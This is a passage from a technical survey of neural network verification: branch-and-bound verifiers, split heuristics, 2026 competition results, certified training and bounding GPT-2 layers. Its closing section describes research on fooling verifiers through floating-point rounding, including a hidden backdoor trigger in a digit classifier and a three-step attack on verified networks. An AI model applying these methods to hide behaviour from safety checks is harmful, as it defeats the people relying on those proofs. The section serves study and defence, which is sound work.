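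These tests don't show whether the local search helps, since a mixed-integer solver can find the maximum without it. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, a later paper by Dutta, Jha and colleagues, tests this by running Sherlock and the solver alone on 16 networks. On a single processor core, Sherlock was faster on the six largest networks, all with more than 1,000 ReLUs. The solver alone was faster on the smaller ones, where both were quick. For two networks, including the largest, with 6,845 ReLUs, the first local search found the maximum, and the solver's first relaxation proved it was the maximum without any splitting.

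### Reluplex

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables and temporarily allows values that break the ReLU's rule. Suppose we want to know whether the example network can output 3 or more. The simplex method might return x1 = x2 = 0 with ReLU outputs of 2, 1 and 0. These add up to 3 and stay within each ReLU's limits, but the first ReLU's input is 0, so its output should be 0 instead of 2.

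Reluplex can repair this by changing the output to 0 or the input to 2. Either change breaks other equations, so the simplex method runs again, and another ReLU may end up wrong. If the repairs don't succeed, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with a ReLU on and one with it off, so that the ReLU becomes an ordinary linear equation in each. The search ends with a witness if every ReLU has the correct output for its input, or with a proof that no witness exists if the linear conditions contradict one another in every case. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, uses the same algorithm with better methods for tightening limits.

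### Branch and bound on the example network

Sherlock's solver and Reluplex are both forms of branch and bound, because they split the problem and discard parts of it. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish input splits, which divide the input set, from neuron splits, which fix a ReLU as on or off. The example below uses both kinds of split.

The best witness is (1, 0.5), with output 2, so we can discard any part whose upper bound is at most 2. We bound each part with a straight line above each ReLU that can still switch. Over the whole box this gives 3, so we split at x1 = 0. In the left half, the inputs to the first two ReLUs lie between −2 and 1, and the input to the third lies between −1 and 1. The new lines add up to

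(x1 + x2 + 2)/3 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/3 − x1 = (4 − x1)/3,

which is at most 5/3, so we discard the left half. In the right half, the third ReLU is always off and the other two have inputs between −1 and 2. Their lines add up to 4·(x1 + 1)/3, which can reach 8/3, so this half needs more splits.

| Part | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 3 | Split at x1 = 0 |
| x1 ≤ 0 | 5/3 | Discard |
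| x1 ≥ 0 | 8/3 | Split the first ReLU |
| x1 ≥ 0, first off | 2 | Discard |
| x1 ≥ 0, first on | 8/3 | Split the second ReLU |
| x1 ≥ 0, first on, second off | 2 | Discard |
| x1 ≥ 0, first on, second on | 2 | Discard |

The four discarded parts cover the whole box, and none can exceed 2, which proves that 2 is the maximum.

We could also have stopped early and still had a valid bound, because the output can't exceed the largest bound among the parts that cover the box. After the first split, for example, that largest bound is 8/3.

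The choice of split matters even in this small problem. Splitting at x2 = 0 instead of x1 = 0 gives a bound of 8/3 for both halves, so we can't discard either. Splitting the first ReLU first works better than splitting either input. If it is off, the bound over the whole box is 2. If it is on, splitting the second ReLU brings the bound to 2 in both remaining parts, so three parts are enough.

Input splits work well for networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, which have five. For an image, halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would create 2^784 parts, so verifiers usually split ReLUs instead. Splitting ReLUs also guarantees that the search ends, because a linear program gives the exact maximum of a part once every ReLU in it is fixed. The number of parts can still grow exponentially. Shmuel and Katz describe how verifiers slow this growth by recomputing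 the limits of the other ReLUs after each split, which may show that some of them can no longer switch.

### Using the splits in the bounds

A linear program can include a split as one more inequality, but backward bound propagation cannot do this directly. If a split fixes a ReLU as on, CROWN replaces that ReLU with its input, then applies the box rule to the whole box, including the region where the ReLU would be off.

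Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this problem with multipliers. Suppose the third ReLU of the example network is on, so that −2·x1 − 1 is at least 0. For any β ≥ 0, every input in this part then satisfies

x1 + x2 ≤ x1 + x2 + β·(−2·x1 − 1).

Applying the box rule to the left-hand side gives an upper limit of 2 for the first ReLU's input. With β = 0.5, the right-hand side becomes x2 − 0.5, which is at most 0.5. This is the exact limit, because the split requires x1 ≤ −0.5. The second ReLU gets the same limit. These tighter limits lower the bound on the network's output in this part from 2 to 1.4, while the true maximum there is 1.

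Every split gets its own multiplier, and β-CROWN improves the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient steps. The bound is valid no matter when the program stops. A verifier can also use the multipliers to detect that a part is empty. If all three ReLUs are on, their inputs must all be at least 0, but those inputs always add up to −1. Giving each condition the same multiplier β therefore lowers the upper bound by β. Since β can be as large as we like, the bound can be made as low as we like, so no input can be in this part. Without the multipliers, a verifier could go on splitting an empty part for a long time.

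Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs on a common set of image-classifier problems. It became the core of α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2021.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real solution satisfies but some fractional ones don't. In network verification, these inequalities often come from parts that the search has already discarded. Suppose we want to know whether the example network's output can exceed 2. We have seen that it can't if the first ReLU is off, so any input that gives an output above 2 must have a₁ = 1. By symmetry, it must also have a₂ = 1. These two conditions rule out a₁ = a₂ = 0.75, the values that gave the earlier bound of 3. With both conditions added, the bound falls to 2, so the output can't exceed 2.

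In general, suppose the search has shown that no violation exists when the ReLUs in a set P are on and those in a set Q are off. The cut is then

(sum of a over P) − (sum of a over Q) ≤ (number of ReLUs in P) − 1.

A cut excludes a combination of ReLU splits everywhere in the search, including in parts where the verifier has not yet split these ReLUs. Cuts that involve fewer ReLUs exclude more of the search space. α,β-CROWN and Marabou both create such cuts. Marabou uses the multipliers that prove a contradiction to identify the splits that caused it.

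Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, collect such facts before the search begins. Their method fixes each ReLU that might switch, first on and then off, and runs a quick bounding pass. It records every case the pass shows to be impossible and every other ReLU that the choice forces on or off. During the search, a logic solver combines these facts to discard parts without bounding them and to shorten new cuts.

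The gain was large in Marabou and small in α,β-CROWN. On three sets of problems, with 20 minutes for each problem, Marabou proved 527 properties with the new facts and 443 without them. It found fewer violations, 628 instead of 647, which Davis and Wu attribute to a chance effect of exploring the parts in a different order. On four sets of image classifiers, α,β-CROWN proved 414 properties instead of 405. Both verifiers already used cuts in the comparison, so these figures measure only what the new facts add.

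### Which ReLU to split next

Most verifiers choose each split using a score that is quick to compute. BaBSR, a widely used rule, estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, uses BaBSR to make a shortlist, then computes the bounds that result from each split on the list.

When a bound is too loose to be conclusive, the method in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead examines the input where the linear bound is worst. The box rule gives this input without extra computation. The verifier runs the network on it, and if the output isn't a real violation, the error must come from ReLUs whose lines are far from their true values at that input.

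They give an example with two ReLUs of equal weight, one with an input between −2 and 18 and the other with an input between −4 and 4. A simple rule would split the first because its range is wider. But if their inputs at the failing point are 8 and 0, the line is too high by 1 for the first and by 2 for the second, so the second is the better choice. In the example network, the bound of 3 comes from points with x1 = 1. At (1, 0), the lines of the first two ReLUs are each too high by 0.5 and the third is exact, so the rule would split one of the first two, which leads to the shortest proof, as shown above.

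The rule ignores errors from the lines below the ReLUs because α-CROWN can adjust the slopes of those lines, while only a split can improve the line above. On three classifiers of small photographs, ignoring these errors cut the average number of splits by 83% to 99%, compared with counting errors from both lines. The comparison with older rules is less favourable. The table shows the average number of splits per image, with the average time in brackets.

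| Classifier | BaBSR | Rule by Li and colleagues | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, deep network | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| Photographs, wide network | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| Photographs, base network | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| Digits | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

On most images the new rule needed no more splits than BaBSR, but a few very hard images dominate the averages. FSB needed the fewest splits on all four networks and was fastest on three, so trying out splits seems worth the extra computation.

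Looking further ahead can help more. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulate two successive splits for each candidate, but only near the start of the search, where a bad choice affects everything below it. In Marabou, they score a split by how many other ReLUs it fixes in each of its two branches. If it fixes p in one branch and q in the other, the basic score is p·q/(p + q + 1). Fixing 5 in each branch scores about 2.3, while fixing 9 in one and 1 in the other scores only 0.8, because the second branch would still be almost as hard as before. The simulation also yields other facts, such as that a ReLU is on everywhere if it is on in both branches of a split.

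With BaBSR as the basic rule, lookahead raised the number of problems that Marabou solved from 30 to 47 on one benchmark, but only from 1,082 to 1,101 on a set of 2,000 digit-recognition problems. In α,β-CROWN, it raised the total from 617 to 619 and cut the time spent on problems that needed splitting by 15% to 24%. There was less to gain there because FSB already looks one split ahead. Lookahead doesn't help on easy problems. One took 0.2 seconds without it and 2.5 seconds with it, while a hard one fell from 538 seconds to 66.

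A verifier must also choose which part to work on next. The simplest version of branch and bound uses a first-come, first-served queue. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) is about this choice. A good order helps the verifier find a violation sooner if there is one, but order matters little if the property holds, because the verifier then has to settle every part. Order also matters when looking for a maximum, because finding a good witness early lets the program discard more parts.

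### Turning a verifier into an optimiser

Strong and colleagues (2020–21) showed that many verifiers need only small changes to find a maximum directly. In a mixed-integer verifier, the programmer removes the condition on the output and maximises the output instead. A verifier that splits the problem also needs a different stopping rule, because it normally stops at the first violation. An optimiser records that input as the best found so far and continues searching.

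They built such an optimiser from Marabou. For each part, it solves a linear program that relaxes every undecided ReLU to y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, within the limits on y. There are three possible results:

- The bound is no better than the best witness, so the program discards the part.
- The solution satisfies the true ReLU equations, so it is the exact maximum of the part and may become the new best witness.
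- Neither is the case, so the program splits another ReLU.

This relaxation lacks the upper side of the triangle. On the example network it would start from a bound of 5, the same bound that interval propagation gives.

The study compared this integrated search with MIPVerify and with bisection, which called the unmodified Marabou. The 785 queries were either for the largest output or for the smallest input change. The collision-avoidance networks had 300 ReLUs, the taxiing networks 32 to 128, and the digit networks 100 to 800. Each run could use one processor for up to two hours. The table shows how many queries each method solved.

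| Task | Queries | MIPVerify | Bisection | Integrated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest output, collision avoidance | 180 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Largest output, taxiing | 180 | 180 | 120 | 126 |
| Smallest change, collision avoidance | 225 | 138 | 123 | 174 |
| Smallest change, digits | 200 | 61 | 29 | 14 |
| Total | 785 | 469 | 354 | 411 |

At least one method solved 522 of the 785 queries, or about two thirds. MIPVerify was the only method to solve 86 of these, and the integrated search was the only one to solve another 36, so running both solves many more queries than running either one. Together they solved all but three of the 522.

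Integrated search outperformed bisection on three of the four tasks and was usually much faster. On the digit task, bisection solved twice as many queries, which Strong and colleagues found surprising and did not explain. Bisection may have done better there because it started with a box half the full size, in which fewer ReLUs can switch. Some of its searches may never have had to consider the full box, whereas an optimiser that looks for the smallest change starts with it.

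The study used small networks and no graphics processors, and the best verifiers can now handle much larger networks. Its comparison of methods is still useful because most later work only checks whether an output can cross a threshold.

### How far does search fall short of the true maximum?

Researchers can use exact answers to check how good the faster search methods are. Strong and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent (PGD) and L-BFGS on the queries for the largest output. The methods' median times were 0.13, 0.19 and 0.35 seconds, respectively. L-BFGS came closest to the true maxima, and many of its answers were nearly exact. On some queries, however, the search methods fell well short of the true maximum, especially when it was large.

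This comparison probably makes the search methods look more accurate than they are, because it includes only queries that an exact method solved within two hours. Nobody knows how far the search methods fell short of the exact answer on the other queries, which may include those on the networks with the most local maxima.

Tjeng and colleagues answered a related question for one type of digit classifier, trained separately for each size of change. They found the exact share of test images that the network misclassifies under some allowed change, and compared it with the share that PGD found.

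| Largest change per pixel | Share found by PGD | Exact share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

PGD missed few of the vulnerable images when the allowed change was small, but it missed about a fifth of them when the allowed change was 0.4. It was most likely to miss an image when the smallest harmful change was just within the limit. The harmful inputs then fill a very small part of the box.

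Relaxations were further from the exact values than this on small digit classifiers. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact smallest change per pixel that produces a chosen wrong label. The best lower bound from several fast methods was, on average, less than half that change. A network that withstands any change of up to 0.1 per pixel would therefore get a guarantee only up to about 0.05.

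## How large a network can be bounded, and how tightly?

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to bound. In 2026, the best verifier proved all 18 properties in a test of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but settled only 123 of 200 questions about image transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

### The 2026 competition

Most of the evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition that began in 2020. For the 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on benchmarks proposed by universities and companies. Each task consists of a network, a description of a violation and a time limit. The main track had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 tasks on 467 networks.

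The rules cap the total time for a benchmark, normally at six hours, so a benchmark with many tasks allows little time for each. The limit per task was 20 seconds for small text classifiers, 100 seconds for several sets of image classifiers, and an average of 20 minutes for the largest network. Ten tools ran on a rented machine with one 24-gigabyte graphics card, and the other three ran on an equally priced one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card. The results therefore show what verifiers can do in minutes on modest hardware.

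The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. These are the results of the top four tools and of SuperSimple, the deliberately simple one:

| Tool | Score | Tasks settled | Violations found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
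| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the tasks. Almost a third of them came from safeNLP, whose text classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled every one of those. Without safeNLP its share is 91%. It also settled all 245 tasks in a smaller second track, some of which involve two networks at once.

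These percentages depend heavily on who chose the tasks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and on one of them, about the stability of a flying robot's controller, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything. But the team also made its image-classifier benchmarks harder by removing the tasks that plain CROWN could already prove. α,β-CROWN's 80% success rate on one of these benchmarks would presumably be higher on images drawn at random.

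Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it finished only 56 tasks behind the winner. It combines known methods, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and adjustable slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards that its developers call "maybe new". The result suggests that turning published methods into a competitive verifier now takes much less work. A newcomer might not be able to do the same, because Bak had already written another verifier, nnenum, and helps to organise the competition.

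### Violations are easier to find than proofs

If projected gradient descent finds no violation, SuperSimple tries to prove the property with CROWN and then α-CROWN, and stops if the bounds are still too loose. It never splits the problem into parts, as branch and bound does, so comparing its results with the winner's shows roughly how much of the competition needs branch and bound.

The totals in the table exaggerate the difference between the two tools, because SuperSimple counts as a participant on only 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN on all 24. On the 16 benchmarks where SuperSimple settled at least one task, α,β-CROWN found 1,087 violations and proved 1,607 properties. SuperSimple found 93% as many violations but proved only 34% as many properties. It also ran without a graphics card, which may have reduced the number of properties it proved.

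Simple bounds are enough for some networks. SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 tasks on a set of malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters. On two sets of image classifiers, it proved none of the 266 properties that α,β-CROWN proved, but the α,β-CROWN team had already removed from those sets every property that plain CROWN could prove.

The high share of violations has a similar weakness, since the count includes only violations that some tool found. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains violations that its designers hid from gradient search. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, Vibecheck found 39 and SuperSimple found none. Nobody knows how often training produces violations this well hidden.

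### From yes-or-no answers to output ranges

Every competition task is a threshold question. Shmuel and Katz note that any common query can be rewritten to ask whether the output of a single-output network can exceed zero. A proof then shows that the maximum is at most zero, and a violation shows that it is above zero, but neither shows how far from zero it is. The scores therefore measure the quality of output ranges only indirectly.

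The difficulty of a threshold question depends on how close the threshold is to the true extreme. The example network's maximum is 2, and the straight lines above its ReLUs prove a bound of 3 without splitting. That bound is enough to rule out outputs above 3.5, but a verifier that uses these lines has to split the problem to rule out outputs above 2.1. Either result would earn 10 points.

A verifier can find an output range by bisection, but the last steps test thresholds very close to the extreme. A tool that settles 94% of the competition's tasks might therefore find far fewer than 94% of the ranges to within a small tolerance.

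The benchmark closest to output range analysis is TLLVerifyBench. Its networks have one output and two inputs, with each input between −2 and 2. Each task asks whether the output can go above, or below, a random number that is about equally likely to be inside or outside the output range. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved all 32 tasks, on networks with up to 67 million parameters. Many of those parameters are zero, and a search over only two inputs is unlikely to miss an extreme. SobolBox also got all 32 right, although it only searches for extreme outputs and doesn't prove bounds.

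### What makes a network hard to bound

The benchmarks differ in so many ways that no single comparison isolates one cause, but together they show why parameter counts mislead.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Road-image generator with distance estimator (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
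| Indoor object classifiers (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

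When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input set, which works even when the inputs range widely. In one benchmark, the verifier must prove that a control system's safety condition holds over the system's entire range of states, which has two to six dimensions. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of the benchmark's tasks.

When researchers first tested verifiers on the collision-avoidance networks, some properties took seconds to check, others took days, and a few runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

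When a network has thousands of inputs, success in bounding its output depends mainly on how much each input may change. MetaRoom has 5,376 inputs, but it covers only tiny camera movements. The VGG-16 tasks allow small changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

In the example network, the upper bound becomes loose once the input box is wide enough. The box is centred at (0.5, 0), and each input can move by up to r. If r is at most 0.25, no ReLU can switch and the upper bound is exact. For r between 0.25 and 0.5, the first two ReLUs can switch. Bounding them from above with lines gives an upper bound of 0.75 + 3r, while the true maximum is 1 + 2r. The gap is therefore r − 0.25, which grows as the box widens.

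In a large network, a wider box also lets more ReLUs in later layers switch on or off. A network with 138 million parameters can therefore be easier to bound than a much smaller one if hardly any of its ReLUs can switch within the box.

The ReluSplitter benchmark shows that undecided ReLUs can make a problem harder even when the function stays the same. It takes an existing network and rewrites it so that ReLUs which could not switch are replaced by ReLUs that can. Suppose a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so the ReLU simply outputs z. We can replace it with

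ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

which also equals z, but both new ReLUs switch at z = 2. The output range is unchanged, while a verifier now has two undecided ReLUs to deal with. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 tasks, PyRAT settled 94 and SuperSimple 52.

The kind of layer matters too. The traffic-sign networks use a function that outputs only −1 or 1, so their values jump. α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the 45 tasks, but no tool proved any property. The other nine tasks are unresolved, and some may also contain violations.

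The image transformers have nearly 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16. Their designers also simplified them, using only two or three layers and an easier form of normalisation than in standard transformers. Each pixel may change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. α,β-CROWN still proved only 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. Another tool, ACT, is recorded as proving all 200, but the benchmark contains hardly any known violations, so false proofs would not show up in the results.

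Attention is a likely reason for the difficulty, because linear bounds on its products are often loose. But the comparison with VGG-16 doesn't isolate the effect of attention, since the transformer tasks had a time limit of 100 seconds instead of about 20 minutes, and the designers had removed the tasks that a method like CROWN could already prove.

Parameters do matter for memory. A backward pass needs one coefficient per input to bound each unit. For 100,000 units and 150,528 input pixels, a full table of about 15 billion coefficients would take up 60 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of the competition's graphics card. A program can compute the table in batches, which saves memory but takes longer.

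Standard implementations of interval propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN store all weights and coefficients on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, regard that GPU's memory as the practical limit on network size. They divide the work among several GPUs using two techniques adapted from the training of large models. The extra memory lets them bound larger networks, but it does not make the bounds tighter.

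### Training networks for tight bounds

Developers can train a network to be easier to bound instead of improving the verifier. This is called certified training, and its simplest form uses interval propagation. For each training image, the program computes an interval for every class score over the box of allowed changes. It then combines the lowest score of the correct class with the highest scores of the other classes and adjusts the weights to reduce the error in this worst case.

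Suppose the correct class has the interval [2, 5] and the only other class has [1, 3]. The network may well classify the original image correctly, but the worst case is a score of 2 against 3, so training keeps pushing the intervals apart, even though those two scores may never occur together. Once the lower end of the correct class's interval is above the upper end of the other's, this proves that no allowed change to the image can alter the network's answer.

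Training a network to have tight interval bounds makes it less accurate. Interval bounds are loose when positive and negative contributions cancel inside the network, so this training discourages weights that rely on such cancellation, which restricts what the network can learn. Later methods therefore rely less on the intervals. For example, MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of two errors, one for an attacked image and one for the worst case computed from the intervals. The attack tends to underestimate the true worst-case error and the intervals overestimate it, so the average can be closer to the true value than either.

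The competition included a benchmark of six classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University had trained with MTL-IBP. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the network is right and the verifier proves that it stays right under every allowed change.

| Images | Change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
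|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 10 classes | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 10 classes | 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 10 classes | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| 200 classes | 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| 200 classes | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The benchmark has no ordinarily trained networks for comparison, but such networks classify well over 90% of the ten-class images correctly. Protection against changes of 2/255 therefore lowers accuracy by roughly ten percentage points or more, and protection against changes of 8/255 lowers it by over thirty. Even a change of 8/255 is small, at about 3% of the brightness scale.

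Because the verifier timed out on some images, it gives only a range for the share that withstand every allowed change. That range is 66.04% to 72.62% for the first network and 60.28% to 74.61% for the wide one, so the wide network could be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy. At 8/255 the range is only about 1.3 percentage points wide, so the verifier nearly determines the exact share, though for a much less accurate network.

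Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, and those runs used about 35 days of computation. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, because a more robust network is of limited use if nobody can prove it is.

For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these tasks, including 18 that had timed out. With an average of six minutes per task, α,β-CROWN settled 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties and found violations of 11 others. SuperSimple found all 11 violations but proved none of the 27 properties.

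Many of the competition's other networks were also specially trained. The 100-class classifiers were trained with CROWN bounds, and the image transformers and safeNLP classifiers were trained on adversarial inputs. The high success rates on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about ordinary networks of the same size.

### Language models

Verifiers can handle small classifiers that take their input from a language model, such as the safeNLP networks. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 safeNLP properties and found violations of the other 662. These results cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger model that turns a sentence into numbers.

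Bounding a language model itself is much harder. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG-16. But in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound it one layer at a time because, they report, verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

Researchers want to know how far they can trust simplified copies of a network's layer. GPT-2 represents each token by 768 numbers, which are hard to interpret, so researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce these numbers from a short list of active features with readable labels. If the copy is inaccurate, the labels may describe something the model does not compute.

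Ladner and Althoff look for the largest difference between a layer and its copy when words in a sentence change. This is an output range problem for the difference of two networks. Attacks give a lower bound on the largest difference, and a verifier gives an upper bound by bisection.

For one kind of copy, the typical upper limit at layer 1 was less than 1 for each of the 768 numbers. An error of that size is substantial, because changing words moved GPT-2's own numbers by similar amounts. Both limits rose in later layers. The attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds cannot fully explain the rise.

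Certified training also helped here, lowering the verified limit by about 90% when Ladner and Althoff retrained the copy at layer 6 for tight bounds. They also tried to prove that a sentence's 20 most active features stay among the top 20 when its words change. Even after retraining, they could prove this for only two or three of the features. GPT-2's own sensitivity to word changes may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases.

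Ladner and Althoff compute bounds over the smallest convex region that contains the internal states a set of altered sentences produces at a layer. The bounds hold for every point in this region, but the main limitation is that the region may miss states that other allowed word replacements would produce. Ideally, a verifier would start with every allowed replacement and carry the whole set through the earlier layers.

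*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes slightly further and bounds attention in GPT-2's first two layers. Computing an attention score involves multiplying two lists of numbers that both depend on the model's 768-number states, so a zonotope that keeps every product needs 768², or about 590,000, terms per score. The method avoids storing these terms by computing the bounds directly from the formula for the score, and it takes about one second per sample.

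In the second layer, with a perturbation size of 0.001, the method certified 47.9% of queries of one type, compared with 0.2% for CROWN. The 480 queries came from only five text samples. CROWN did better than interval propagation on small models but worse on GPT-2, so a method's ranking on small transformers may not carry over to larger ones.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studies interval propagation over inputs of unlimited length for recurrent models, which read a text one token at a time and update a state of fixed size.

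A simple case shows why interval propagation can suit recurrent models. Suppose a state h is updated by h ← 0.9·h + x, and each x may vary within an interval of width w. The interval for h never becomes wider than w/(1 − 0.9) = 10w, however long the text is. In some recurrent models, such as Mamba, the factor that multiplies h depends on the text, so the width of the bound depends on how close to 1 that factor can get.

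## Can a computed bound be trusted?

A proved bound on a network's output can still be false. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, a correct program and a network that runs exactly as written. Real verifiers round their numbers and sometimes contain bugs, and the network in use may calculate its outputs differently from the one the verifier analysed.

### Rounding errors in the verifier

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round the result of each operation. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. Near 10^17, neighbouring numbers are 16 apart, so 10^17 + 1 rounds back to 10^17. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

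- (10^17 − 10^17) + 1 = 1
- (10^17 + 1) − 10^17 = 0

Rounding can make a bound false even when all the numbers are small. Suppose a program keeps three significant digits and adds two upper limits of 1.004. It rounds each to 1.00 and reports a bound of 2.00, but the true sum can reach 2.008. Errors in 64-bit arithmetic are far smaller, so they usually matter only when a bound is very close to the threshold.

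Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network on which the error is large. Their target was MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. The network has one input x between 0 and 1, and one of its ReLUs computes

ReLU(ω·B − ω + 1),

where ω is a huge weight such as 10^17. B equals 1 for x up to 0.5 and is smaller for larger x. For x up to 0.5, the exact value of this ReLU is 1, which changes the network's classification. The network computes this value correctly if it adds the final 1 last, as the study assumes. The solvers behind MIPVerify lost the 1 and concluded that no input changes the classification. Zombori and colleagues tried three solvers on 8,500 combinations of weights, and all three were wrong every time.

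They then used this ReLU as the switch for a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top left pixel is above 0.05, the classifier shifts its answer by one, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is 0 in every image of the data set, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. When each pixel may change by up to 0.1, an attacker can trigger the backdoor on every image, so the true error rate is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the classifier without the backdoor.

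Anyone who inspects the network would notice a weight of 10^17, but a chain of 20 layers with weights of about 7 has the same effect. In tests on networks disguised this way, the attack still worked at least 92% of the time.

As a defence, the study proposes randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%, but the two huge weights no longer cancel, and the difference between them is far larger than 1. This turns the backdoor off permanently in half of the cases. In the rest, the backdoor still works, but the verifier can now detect it. In one such case, MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

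### Differences between the analysed network and the one in use

Even a verifier that makes no rounding errors can be wrong about how the network behaves on a real device. It would prove that the ReLU above outputs 1 whenever x is at most 0.5. But the device rounds as it adds, and if it adds the terms in another order, the output is 0. The order may vary between runs, because parallel processors split a long sum into pieces. A designer could exploit the difference between exact and rounded results to make a network behave well under analysis and badly on particular hardware.

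Networks that nobody designed to deceive can also show a difference. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked two image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, without changing their weights. They assumed that the attacker can choose the original image as well as the altered one. Their method has three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove that no allowed change alters the label.
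2. Find the allowed input that comes closest to a different label.
3. Change its pixels at random by up to 0.0000002, staying within the allowed set, until the running network gives a wrong label.

They ran the same networks with five methods of computing the convolutional layers, all available in one software library. For each method, they tried 32 images from each of two data sets. The table shows how many of MIPVerify's claims they refuted.

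| Method | Digits | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method saves time by rearranging the calculation, which makes its rounding errors larger. In total, the attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases.

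These failures all came from images that the attackers had altered so that MIPVerify could only just verify them. The random changes never overcame a lead of more than about 0.0003 for the correct class. A bound that clears its threshold by 0.1 is therefore probably safe on similar networks, but Jia and Rinard warn against relying on a fixed safety margin, because someone who controls the weights can multiply all the scores by a large number, which multiplies the rounding errors too.

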